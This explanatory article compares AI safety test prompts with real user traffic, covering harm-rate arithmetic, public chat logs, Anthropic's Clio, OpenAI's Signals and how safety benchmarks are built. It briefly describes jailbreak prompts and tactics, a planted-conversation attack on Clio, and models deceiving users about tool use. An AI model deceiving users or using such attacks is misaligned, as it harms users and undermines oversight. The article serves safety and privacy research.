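# How real user requests to AI assistants differ from the prompts used in pre-release safety tests

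## Test prompts, real requests and rates of harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write replies to users' text. Some replies can do harm, for example by explaining how to make a poison gas or by encouraging someone who is thinking of suicide. Before releasing a new model, developers send it prompts that are likely to produce such replies and count how many it gives. After release, people mostly ask for other things, such as help with rewriting a letter, understanding a rash or fixing a program that won't run. The rate of harmful replies in the test can therefore differ from the rate in use, and the size of the gap depends largely on how the test prompts differ from real traffic, meaning the requests that users send to a released model.

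### What happens in a safety test

The developer starts with a safety test set, a fixed collection of prompts sorted into harm categories such as self-harm or sexual content. The model answers each prompt, and a grader, often another language model working from written criteria, marks each reply as harmful or acceptable. The unsafe rate is the share of prompts that get a harmful reply. Developers often publish the share that get an acceptable reply in the system card, a report on the model that includes its safety results.

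Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, describes a typical test. It covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and each case consists of one user message and the model's reply. When the testers used the API with no standing instructions, 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless. On the consumer site Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds such instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The unsafe rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, about an elevenfold difference for the same underlying model. An unsafe rate thus applies to a model in a particular set-up, and the test set-up usually differs somewhat from the one users meet, because both Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests without some of the released product's filters and monitors.

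The grading criteria also affect the measured rate of harm. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to give the injection dose a user asked for, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. The company is deliberately this strict so that it sees more kinds of failure. That is sensible for finding flaws, but the resulting percentage is a poor guide to how many users would come to harm.

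Chance also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exploring the range of inputs that draw out harmful replies and exploring the range of replies that one input can produce. Most tests take only one or a few replies per prompt, so testers learn little about the second. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that collected 100 replies to each of 90 prompts from every model. With that much repetition, models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can turn out to differ tenfold in the number of failures to expect in use.

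### The worst case and the usual case

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes two intertwined goals that developers have for safety testing. One is to learn how a model behaves under stress, in situations that rarely arise in use. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehaviour the model will show after release, and how often. The first goal calls for the prompts most likely to elicit the model's worst behaviour, while the second calls for a representative sample of what users send.

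Published tests lean heavily towards the worst case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a main test set built from difficult real conversations, around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" and gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18, so treating these scores as forecasts of error rates in ordinary use goes against its advice.

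Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, the standard test sets that many laboratories share. They found a gap between what the benchmarks are meant to be useful for and how useful they are for evaluating released systems. They also found no clear view of how to deal with threats to external validity, which are reasons a result might not hold outside the test. The sample is small, but developers are well placed to judge the benchmarks.

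The difference between the two aims can be put in numbers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give every prompt an elicitation probability: the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a batch of *n* prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define among other things:

- the worst-query risk, which is simply the largest of the probabilities;
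- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers every prompt once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response. The worst-query risk, which is the highest chance for any single prompt, is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one prompt produces a harmful response, is about 63%. Now suppose instead that one prompt reliably yields instructions for a nerve agent and all the others are harmless. The worst-query risk is then 100%. The average chance per prompt is one in 100,000 in both cases, but a developer would respond to them quite differently.

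Jones and colleagues also point out that a test can miss failures because its prompts come from a different distribution than real requests, or because it has too few prompts. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. Even a perfectly representative test set of that size would miss most behaviours that occur once in a million requests.

### The overall rate and how a test set changes it

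For the second aim, the quantity of interest is the overall rate of harmful replies in use. Divide all requests into types, numbered *k*. Then

**R = Σₖ (share of type k) × (harm rate on type k)**

where the shares add up to 1 and the harm rate is the fraction of replies to that type which are harmful. Multiplied by 100,000, R becomes a production rate, the usual way of reporting how often graders find an unwanted output in real traffic. The average score on a test set has the same form, with the test set's shares in place of the real ones. The two averages are sure to agree only if the shares match or if the model does equally badly on every type.

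The mix of requests can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Of 100,000 turns, 99,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are provocative. A developer replaces its model with one that responds harmfully half as often to provocative requests but twice as often to ordinary ones.

| Type of request | Turns | Old model: harm rate | Old model: harmful replies | New model: harm rate | New model: harmful replies |
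|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 0.05% | 49.5 | 0.10% | 99 |
| Provocative | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2.5% | 25 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.0995% | 99.5 | 0.124% | 124 |

Suppose 1% of users' requests are provocative, and a new version of a model halves the unsafe rate on those requests from 5% to 2.5% but doubles the rate on ordinary requests from 0.05% to 0.1%. A developer who tested only provocative prompts would report an improvement, but users would receive about a quarter more harmful replies. A rise in the ordinary rate to a little over 0.075% would be enough to cancel the gain.

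Adding a few ordinary prompts to the test would hardly help. Among 1,000 of them, the developer should expect on average 0.5 harmful replies from the old model and 1 from the new, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The rates of harm on provocative test prompts and on real requests can move in the same direction. Training that makes a model more careful may well lower both, and the test then correctly shows the direction of change in real use. Whether the two rates do move together has to be measured, and OpenAI's forecasting study is the main attempt to do so.

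R can also change when the model doesn't. If the provocative share of traffic doubles to 2%, the old model produces 149 harmful replies per 100,000 turns instead of 99.5. Calculating R therefore requires estimating these shares from records of use, such as the public conversation collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M or the private traffic that Anthropic analyses with its tool Clio.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction along these lines. For each harm category, it multiplies the share of test prompts that the model did not refuse by the category's share of real traffic. Its example is an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and traffic shares from WildChat. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm test prompts, and self-harm made up 0.05% of traffic, which gives about 1 unrefused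 request per 100,000. It refused 84.8% of sexual content prompts, and that category made up 5.93% of traffic, which gives about 900 per 100,000. Most of the gap between the two results comes from the traffic shares, which differ by a factor of about 120, while the rates of non-refusal differ by a factor of seven. The paper prints a result of about 120 for sexual content instead of 900, which does not follow from its own formula.

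These numbers are better for comparing categories than for forecasting. The correction adjusts each category's share of requests, but not for differences between test prompts and real requests within a category. If a test's self-harm prompts are much more devious than the messages users write about self-harm, the test's harm rate is the wrong one to use in the formula. The correction also counts every request the model doesn't refuse as a harm, although a model can respond well to a request about a dangerous topic.

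### What a clean result can support

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench benchmark, its harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. However, a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still pass such a test 59% of the time. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent draws, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates, which weakens the evidence further.

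The bound applies only to prompts drawn the way the test prompts were. Kaur shows that it gives no upper limit for requests drawn in some other way. Suppose a model fails on exactly one group of requests, which almost never turns up in the test but makes up nearly all of real traffic. The model would pass the test and fail nearly every user. No such model exists, but we need knowledge from outside the test to rule it out. Applying the test result to real use therefore requires an additional assumption that links the two.

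One natural assumption is that ordinary requests are never riskier than test prompts. If that holds, the test score is an upper limit on R. It holds in the invented example, where the new model scores 2.5% on provocative prompts and R is 0.124%. But a limit about twenty times the true figure is not much use, and it could not have revealed that R went up. To conclude from a falling test score that users are getting safer replies, a developer needs a second, stronger assumption, that any rise in harm on ordinary requests is too small to cancel the gain. That assumption is false in the example, where the rise outweighed the gain.

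Kaur lists two requirements besides a representative test. The test must have enough prompts, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the wordings it was tested on. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps meet the requirement for enough prompts but not the other two.

### Harmful requests, harmful replies and how bad they are

Harmful requests are easy to confuse with harmful replies, partly because studies of user logs often count requests while safety tests grade replies. In the invented example, 1% of all requests are provocative. This share is their base rate, and it is the same whichever model is running. The old model answers 95% of provocative requests harmlessly, and almost half of its harmful replies follow ordinary requests. With the new model, four in five harmful replies follow ordinary requests.

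For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the share of replies that were harmless. For benign requests on sensitive subjects, it reports the share that the model wrongly refused, which for Fable 5.1 was 0% through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Neither measure includes harmful replies to benign requests. Such replies do occur. For example, Williams and colleagues track cases where a model deceives the user about having used a tool, which can happen even when the request is benign.

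R also doesn't measure severity, since it counts a crude insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one harmful reply each. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems normally multiply the likelihood of a failure by its severity, but this is rare in AI safety testing. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

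The new model produces more harmful replies, but it may still be safer if harmful replies to provocative requests are worse than harmful replies to ordinary ones. If they are ten times as bad, the old model scores 549.5 units of harm per 100,000 turns and the new model 349. The new model scores lower once they are more than about twice as bad. Someone who cares mainly about the gravest harms could therefore accept the table's numbers and reasonably prefer the new model.

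The very worst harms are too rare for tests to estimate their frequency. Kaur calculates that if one reply in 100,000 is harmful, even a test of 100,000 prompts will find no harmful replies 37% of the time. Developers who worry about such failures have to look for them with prompts designed to cause them, which is why Williams and colleagues still call stress tests crucial, even though they want better frequency estimates.

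## How researchers see what users ask

AI companies hold most of the records that could show how common each type of request is, and they keep the text private. Outsiders can read a few public logs, chiefly WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but these come from free websites that attracted unusual visitors. Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics about their own customers, who are more typical users, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check that they were categorized correctly.

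### WildChat

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They collected conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One chatbot ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other ran GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the team could publish or share their data. They typed into a text box, so the log contains no photos or uploaded files.

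The chatbots recorded each turn separately, and the team joined the turns into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. The team kept 14,743 of these conversations for a benchmark called WildBench and released the other 1,039,785. The log covers 204,736 IP addresses, which is only a rough count of users because some people's addresses changed during a conversation.

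Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that most WildChat users probably had some connection to the IT world, because those are the people who visit Hugging Face. People also shared the link on several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented. Anonymity is the most serious problem for estimating harm, because it may attract people who want to write things they would avoid writing on a site that requires registration. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns, against 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the flagged rate can differ by a factor of two even between sites without accounts.

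A few persistent users can also distort the log. It contains many copies of well-known jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety training. One appears 3,903 times but came from 211 users. A million conversations collected this way carry less information than a million independent requests would, and the shares of rare categories are especially unreliable.

The later WildChat-4.8M extends the collection to roughly 4.8 million conversations. Its traffic has irregular spikes, so a topic's share in a given month may reflect a short burst instead of a lasting change in what people want. Anyone using it to track trends should check whether the result holds when the busiest days are excluded.

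### LMSYS-Chat-1M

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on a site built for comparing models. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two and see their answers side by side, or put a question to two unnamed models in a "battle". The team regularly published rankings of the models to keep people interested. The site was free, and visitors had to accept the terms of use but did not have to register. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses.

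Such a site appeals to people who enjoy testing models, and Zheng and colleagues report that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers. Some presumably tested the models for fun in the same ways safety testers do, so the log is a poor guide to how real requests differ from test prompts.

Some of the prompts probably weren't typed by hand. The team grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by meaning and found that at least two clusters held many prompts built on the same template. They suspect that users wrote scripts to submit these in batches, and they warn that their topic figures might not match the real distribution. They deliberately kept the duplicates so that the log would reflect what the site received. That is defensible, since people send scripted requests to commercial models too, but the share of scripted requests may differ elsewhere.

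The replies are less useful than the prompts. Vicuna-13B, an open model and the site's default, appears in 490,712 of the conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Statistics on harmful replies in the log therefore mostly reflect a weak model from 2023.

Zhao and colleagues cut names, phone numbers and other personal details out of the text and kept the rest, while Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained such details. People who want help with a CV or a letter to their landlord often include personal details, so LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has too few of these requests.

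Both logs have flaws, but they contain the users' own words, so a researcher can read a request, send it to a newer model and grade the reply. The companies' published statistics don't allow this.

### Clio and Anthropic's traffic

Anthropic wanted to learn what its customers ask for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its solution, in which Claude models do the reading and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. The system works in four steps:

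1. Clio extracts facets from each conversation, which are attributes such as its topic, language or number of turns. A program counts the turns, while a Claude model answers questions like "what task did the user want done?"
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers constructed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters.
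3. Claude looks at samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there can be thousands, into a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

The k-means step begins with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. In doing so it tries to make this sum small:

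**Σⱼ Σ (x in cluster j) ‖x − μⱼ‖²**

Here x is an embedding and μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly, so a lone request about making a nerve agent could easily be grouped with questions about chemistry homework.

Clio filters out private information at four points. Claude has instructions to leave it out when answering questions about a conversation and when describing a cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal something private. In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the final clusters.

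Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on model-written conversations whose topics they already knew. They divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated 19,476 chats in several languages. Clio grouped the chats into its own clusters and assigned them to the broad categories. It reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That is a good result on a fairly easy test. The chats came from a neat hierarchy of topics, which is also the structure Clio tries to find. Real conversations are less orderly, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. The test also covered only topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt.

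### Rare requests and the size of clusters

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous request. A sample of a million conversations would include about ten. If Clio required at least 50 conversations per cluster, those ten could not form their own cluster. A minimum cluster size protects users, but it also hides the kind of request that worries safety testers most.

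Clio is better at finding patterns across conversations that nobody could see in a single one. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found a coordinated operation. For this kind of enforcement work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The public sees only selected examples from this work.

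Even for common requests, the clusters give weak estimates of how often something happens. Anthropic advises researchers to use them for understanding what kinds of issues occur and to count with fixed categories instead. It gives several reasons:

- Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters.
- If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial.
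- The instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A label can therefore sound worse than the typical conversation under it.

For these reasons, a cluster called "requests for illegal drugs advice" can show that such requests exist, but its size is not a reliable base rate for the formula for the overall harm rate.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

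Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and in 2026 opened it to three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group designed its own questions and received results on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could demand changes for only a few reasons, such as user privacy or factual accuracy, and it published the aggregate results.

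The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to differences between the two populations, as WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Public logs can therefore mislead researchers even when they are used only to check a method.

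Anthropic also removed or edited some results before handing them over, affecting less than 5% of conversations in each study. It generally shared descriptions of what people had tried to do in breach of its rules, but withheld descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves out the data most relevant to comparing jailbreak prompts in safety tests with those in real use.

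### An attack on Clio's privacy

None of Clio's filters comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat them all at once. The hypothetical attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age, gender and some symptoms, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations designed to fall into the same cluster as that person's conversation and to influence the model that describes the cluster. If the attack succeeds, the published description includes the disease.

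The three researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Their targets were invented medical chats, which they mixed with real chats from WildChat. Success depended heavily on the copy's language models, how much the attacker knew and how much data the copy processed. With 1,000 chats, an attacker who knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the disease from up to 65% of target chats, depending on the models. With five known symptoms, this rose to as much as 77%. When the copy ran on Claude models and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 26% of target chats with 1,000 chats in total and 2% with 100,000. When the attacker named a disease, it was almost never wrong.

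Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker wouldn't know when a study would take place, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and the team couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't cover an attacker with inside knowledge of a study who plants conversations, and that audits are most informative when auditors assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

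The danger to an ordinary user looks small at the scale of Anthropic's studies, but the attack shows that several imperfect filters in a row don't guarantee privacy. Even a 2% success rate would expose some people. Fixing the problem may leave researchers with less detail. After the Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, Anthropic planned much higher minimums for the number of users in a cluster, which would hide more of the rare requests.

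### How OpenAI classifies messages

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted a sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations into fixed categories instead of letting clusters emerge. Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, puts the core sample at 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, with one user message drawn from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model assigned the labels. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, researchers did not read any user messages.

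OpenAI later published the instructions it gave the classifying model. The model receives a message and the earlier conversation, and must answer a narrow question about that message. One question is whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" doesn't. Another is whether the user wants information, wants a task done or is merely expressing something. OpenAI also tells the model not to obey any commands in the conversation, since they might change the label.

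OpenAI uses a third question to assign one of 24 topic labels, such as translation, cooking or computer programming, and then combines the labels into seven broad topics. None of the 24 is a harm category. A bedtime story and a graphic torture scene can both count as fiction, and a question about medication gets a health label even if the user wants to overdose. The study can therefore show how common ordinary types of request are, but not how many requests are harmful.

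Some analyses also needed information about groups of users. Researchers ran these in a "data clean room", which allowed only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

Staff couldn't read private messages, so they needed other text to check the classifier on. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the researchers compared the classifier's labels with human ones and that it also performed well on messages from WildChat. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the WildChat sample had 149 conversations. That is enough to show whether the classifier confuses common topics, but too few to show much about rare ones.

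Suppose researchers add a harm category that truly accounts for 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000. The classifier finds all 50 but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the remaining messages, or about 100. The estimated share is then about three times the true one. A check on 149 harmless messages would have only about a 14% chance of catching even one such error. Every automatic count of rare requests has this problem, including counts based on public logs.

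Results also depend on whether researchers count conversations or turns. Sampling one message per conversation keeps long conversations from dominating the sample, but rates in production are usually calculated per turn. If one person spends 40 turns on a role-play and another asks a single question about pasta, the two count equally by conversation but 40 to 1 by turn. A researcher who combines shares from one kind of count with harm rates from the other will get the wrong total.

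### Formal privacy guarantees

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced Signals, a series of public statistics on ChatGPT use that uses the same classifier instructions. Its first release covers July 2024 to December 2025, with 100,000 messages from each month. Unlike Clio, it offers differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the published numbers can depend on any one message. Take two sets of messages, D and D′, that differ by a single message. For every set S of possible published results, the method M must satisfy:

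**P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ**

A smaller ε means stronger protection. OpenAI uses ε = 2 and sets δ to one divided by the number of messages sent in the period. Ignoring δ, which is tiny, adding or removing one message can make a result at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts behind each statistic. The amount of noise depends on how far one message could shift the results. A message can affect at most 21 of the published breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so the maximum combined shift is 1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the statistics less precise.

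The guarantee covers individual messages rather than users, so someone who mentions an illness in dozens of messages has weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. It still holds however much an attacker knows from other sources, whereas Clio's protection depends on how well several models follow instructions.

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees for Clio but found them difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Adding noise to a count under a label chosen in advance is much easier. Signals can offer a guarantee partly because it does not search for unexpected uses. A compromise may be possible, since Annamalai and colleagues name URANIA as a system that extracts insights from chats with formal guarantees.

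Signals is no better than Clio at detecting rare harms. A request that makes up one message in 100,000 would appear about once in a month's sample. OpenAI also rounds shares to the nearest 0.1%, so anything below 0.05% would appear as zero. In the correction by Yu and colleagues, self-harm made up 0.05% of WildChat traffic, which is at that limit.

### What each source leaves out

Researchers outside the companies have also combined smaller collections. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pools seven existing datasets of real conversations. It holds 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. This range helps researchers compare products, which they can't do with a single company's data. But the collection is small enough that they can learn little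 from it about rare requests, and pooling datasets doesn't remove the biases in how each team recruited its users.

The table sets out the main gaps in each source.

| Source | Whose requests it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors to two free chatbots on Hugging Face | Users of commercial apps, business accounts, attachments |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for comparing models | Users of commercial apps, business accounts, conversations with detected personal details |
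| Clio (2024 study) | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Team and Enterprise accounts, API traffic, clusters below the minimum size |
| Anthropic Insights (2026 studies) | Free, Pro and Max users of Claude.ai and Claude Code | Team and Enterprise accounts, API traffic, Claude Code users who had not opted in to model training, descriptions of how users evaded safeguards |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Users on consumer plans | Business and education accounts, API traffic, users who opted out of training, under-18s, logged-out users, banned accounts, deleted chats |
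| OpenAI Signals (individual data) | Adults on consumer plans | Enterprise accounts, API traffic, users who opted out of training |

Some of these omissions affect estimates of harmful requests more than estimates of ordinary topics. People who send dangerous requests are more likely than others to lose their accounts, and may well be more likely to delete their chats. Solveo says the ChatGPT study excludes both groups, which probably gives its sample a smaller share of harmful requests than the full traffic. WildChat has the opposite bias, because anonymity probably attracts such users. The true share of harmful requests on a large commercial product may lie between what the two samples would show, but no published figure narrows the range.

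Neither of OpenAI's sources includes requests from users under 18. This is another serious gap, because developers run separate safety tests for young users.

None of the company data in the table covers business or API traffic. API traffic consists of requests that other companies' software sends to a model, often with those companies' own standing instructions and without a person typing each message. OpenAI now publishes a separate Enterprise Signals series, which tracks adoption across industries and business functions. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues published none of those results. Outsiders therefore have almost no data to estimate the shares in the harm-rate formula for requests that reach a model through other companies' products.

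## How safety test sets are made

Many of the prompts researchers use to test AI models are public, unlike most of what people send to commercial AI assistants. To make a safety test set, researchers usually choose harm categories, write or collect prompts, keep the ones that cause failures, remove duplicates and decide how to grade the replies. They have good reasons for each step, but each also makes the prompts less like a random sample of real requests.

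### Choosing the harms

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks using triggers that the makers chose in advance. Only 72 state which risks they leave out.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that testers who work from a fixed list of harms can't see what is missing from it. Automated attackers can try thousands of ways to cause the listed harms, but they don't reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this with bank security in the early 1990s, when cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics behind cash machines, but almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. The comparison gives good reason to suspect that AI tests also miss harms, but it doesn't measure how much harm they miss.

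Test makers often write the same number of prompts for every category so that they can measure each one equally well. For example, SORRY-Bench has ten basic prompts for each of 44 categories. In WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT, sexual content is about 120 times as common as self-harm.

Practical limits also affect which questions a test includes. Kaur describes a Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, whose developers had to get their questions past the filters of commercial AI services. They removed questions with highly sensitive keywords and kept 300 in each of seven categories. The removed questions may well have been among the most informative.

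### Writing the prompts

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 for testing or improving the safety of language models. The table combines counts from this review with some from Yu and colleagues, and the groups overlap.

| Feature | Datasets | Share | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, mostly by the dataset's own authors | 70 of 144 | 48.6% | Röttger and colleagues |
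| Made from templates | 26 of 144 | 18.1% | Röttger and colleagues |
| Generated entirely by language models | 21 of the 102 published since 2023 | 20.6% | Röttger and colleagues |
| Taken wholly or partly from older datasets | 34 of the 59 published in 2024 | 57.6% | Röttger and colleagues |
| Isolated single turns | 143 of 210 | 68% | Yu and colleagues |
| Fixed data | 186 of 210 | 89% | Yu and colleagues |

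Very few of the datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. When people other than the authors wrote the prompts, they were mostly paid crowdworkers or contestants in online competitions.

Templates and language models make it easy to produce many prompts. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, combines 26 sentence patterns with around 600 descriptions of people to get 459,800 test cases. One team asked GPT-3.5 for 200 harmful questions, and another used a language model to expand a small set of cyberattack instructions into 1,000. Röttger and colleagues doubt that such methods can reproduce the messiness of real requests.

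People who write test prompts also want them to be obviously harmful. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), AdvBench and HarmBench overuse incriminating phrases such as "commit identity theft", which real wrongdoers rarely write. Röttger and colleagues argue that sets of jailbreak prompts may resemble what a skilled attacker sends, but leave out requests from vulnerable people who mean no harm and could still receive a dangerous answer.

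Some makers of safety test sets borrow from real users. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how WildJailbreak's makers produced its hardest prompts by rewriting plain harmful requests, each with two to seven randomly chosen tactics from real jailbreak attempts. Users may never have combined the tactics in those ways.

### The main public sets

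Most well-known safety test sets are small. Several of the sizes below come from Kaur and *ALTSTEER* (2026), and the SimpleSafetyTests figure comes from *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025).

| Set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 prompts | Direct instructions to do something harmful |
| HarmBench | 400 behaviours | About 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a supporting text and 100 about copyright |
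| StrongREJECT | 313 prompts | Harmful questions, with a grader that scores how specific and convincing the answer is |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours | Requests for testing jailbreak methods |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 prompts | Instructions involving crime, violence and other harms |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Five high-risk areas, including self-harm, scams and child abuse |
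| XSTest | 250 safe prompts | Harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 basic prompts | Ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories |
| AILuminate 1.0 | About 24,000 prompts | Twelve hazard categories, with half of the prompts kept secret |
| BeaverTails | About 330,000 samples | Prompts with replies, labelled safe or unsafe, in 14 harm categories |

These sizes aren't directly comparable. BeaverTails includes replies from other models, so researchers can use it to train a classifier as well as to test a model. XSTest measures excessive caution, so a model that refused everything would fail it but get a perfect score on AdvBench.

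AILuminate, made by the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps half of its prompts secret. This helps because developers' training data may include prompts from any public set, and a model can then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general.

Developers use private data as well as public test sets. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and used undisclosed private data for 11 of those 16. Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14 of the open datasets.

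### Keeping the prompts that cause failures

Developers look for prompts that models handle badly, because prompts that every model handles well reveal little about where to improve. OpenAI finds many of these in its own traffic. Williams and colleagues describe its Challenging Prompts as "production prompts that previously induced model misbehavior". OpenAI collects these prompts by harm category, runs a new model on the same conversations and grades the new replies.

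These prompts keep the wording and context of real conversations, which is an advantage over invented ones. However, OpenAI removed nearly all the conversations that went well, so Challenging Prompts can show what a difficult self-harm conversation looks like but can't be used to estimate how many conversations are difficult.

Building a test from an older model's failures also tends to make new models look safer by comparison. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of the same 10,000 requests, but only 20 of their failures overlap. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model would have an unsafe rate of 100% and the new one 20%, although they are equally safe on the full 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier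 models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data. This helps show whether Astra can resist attacks other than those it trained on, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

Developers replace tests once models do too well on them. OpenAI introduced its current set of Challenging Prompts because earlier models had nearly reached the top of its "Standard" tests, and it has dropped two tests of hidden instructions in outside content for the same reason. Because the tests get harder as models improve, the unsafe rate could stay at 5% for two years even if models had improved a lot. OpenAI therefore warns against comparing scores across system cards.

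### What developers test in 2026

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes several test sets besides the main one. The tests for users under 18 use difficult cases from real traffic in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. The tests for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, grade the model's actions as well as its final message. Other tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model can recognize the danger only from the whole exchange, not from any single message.

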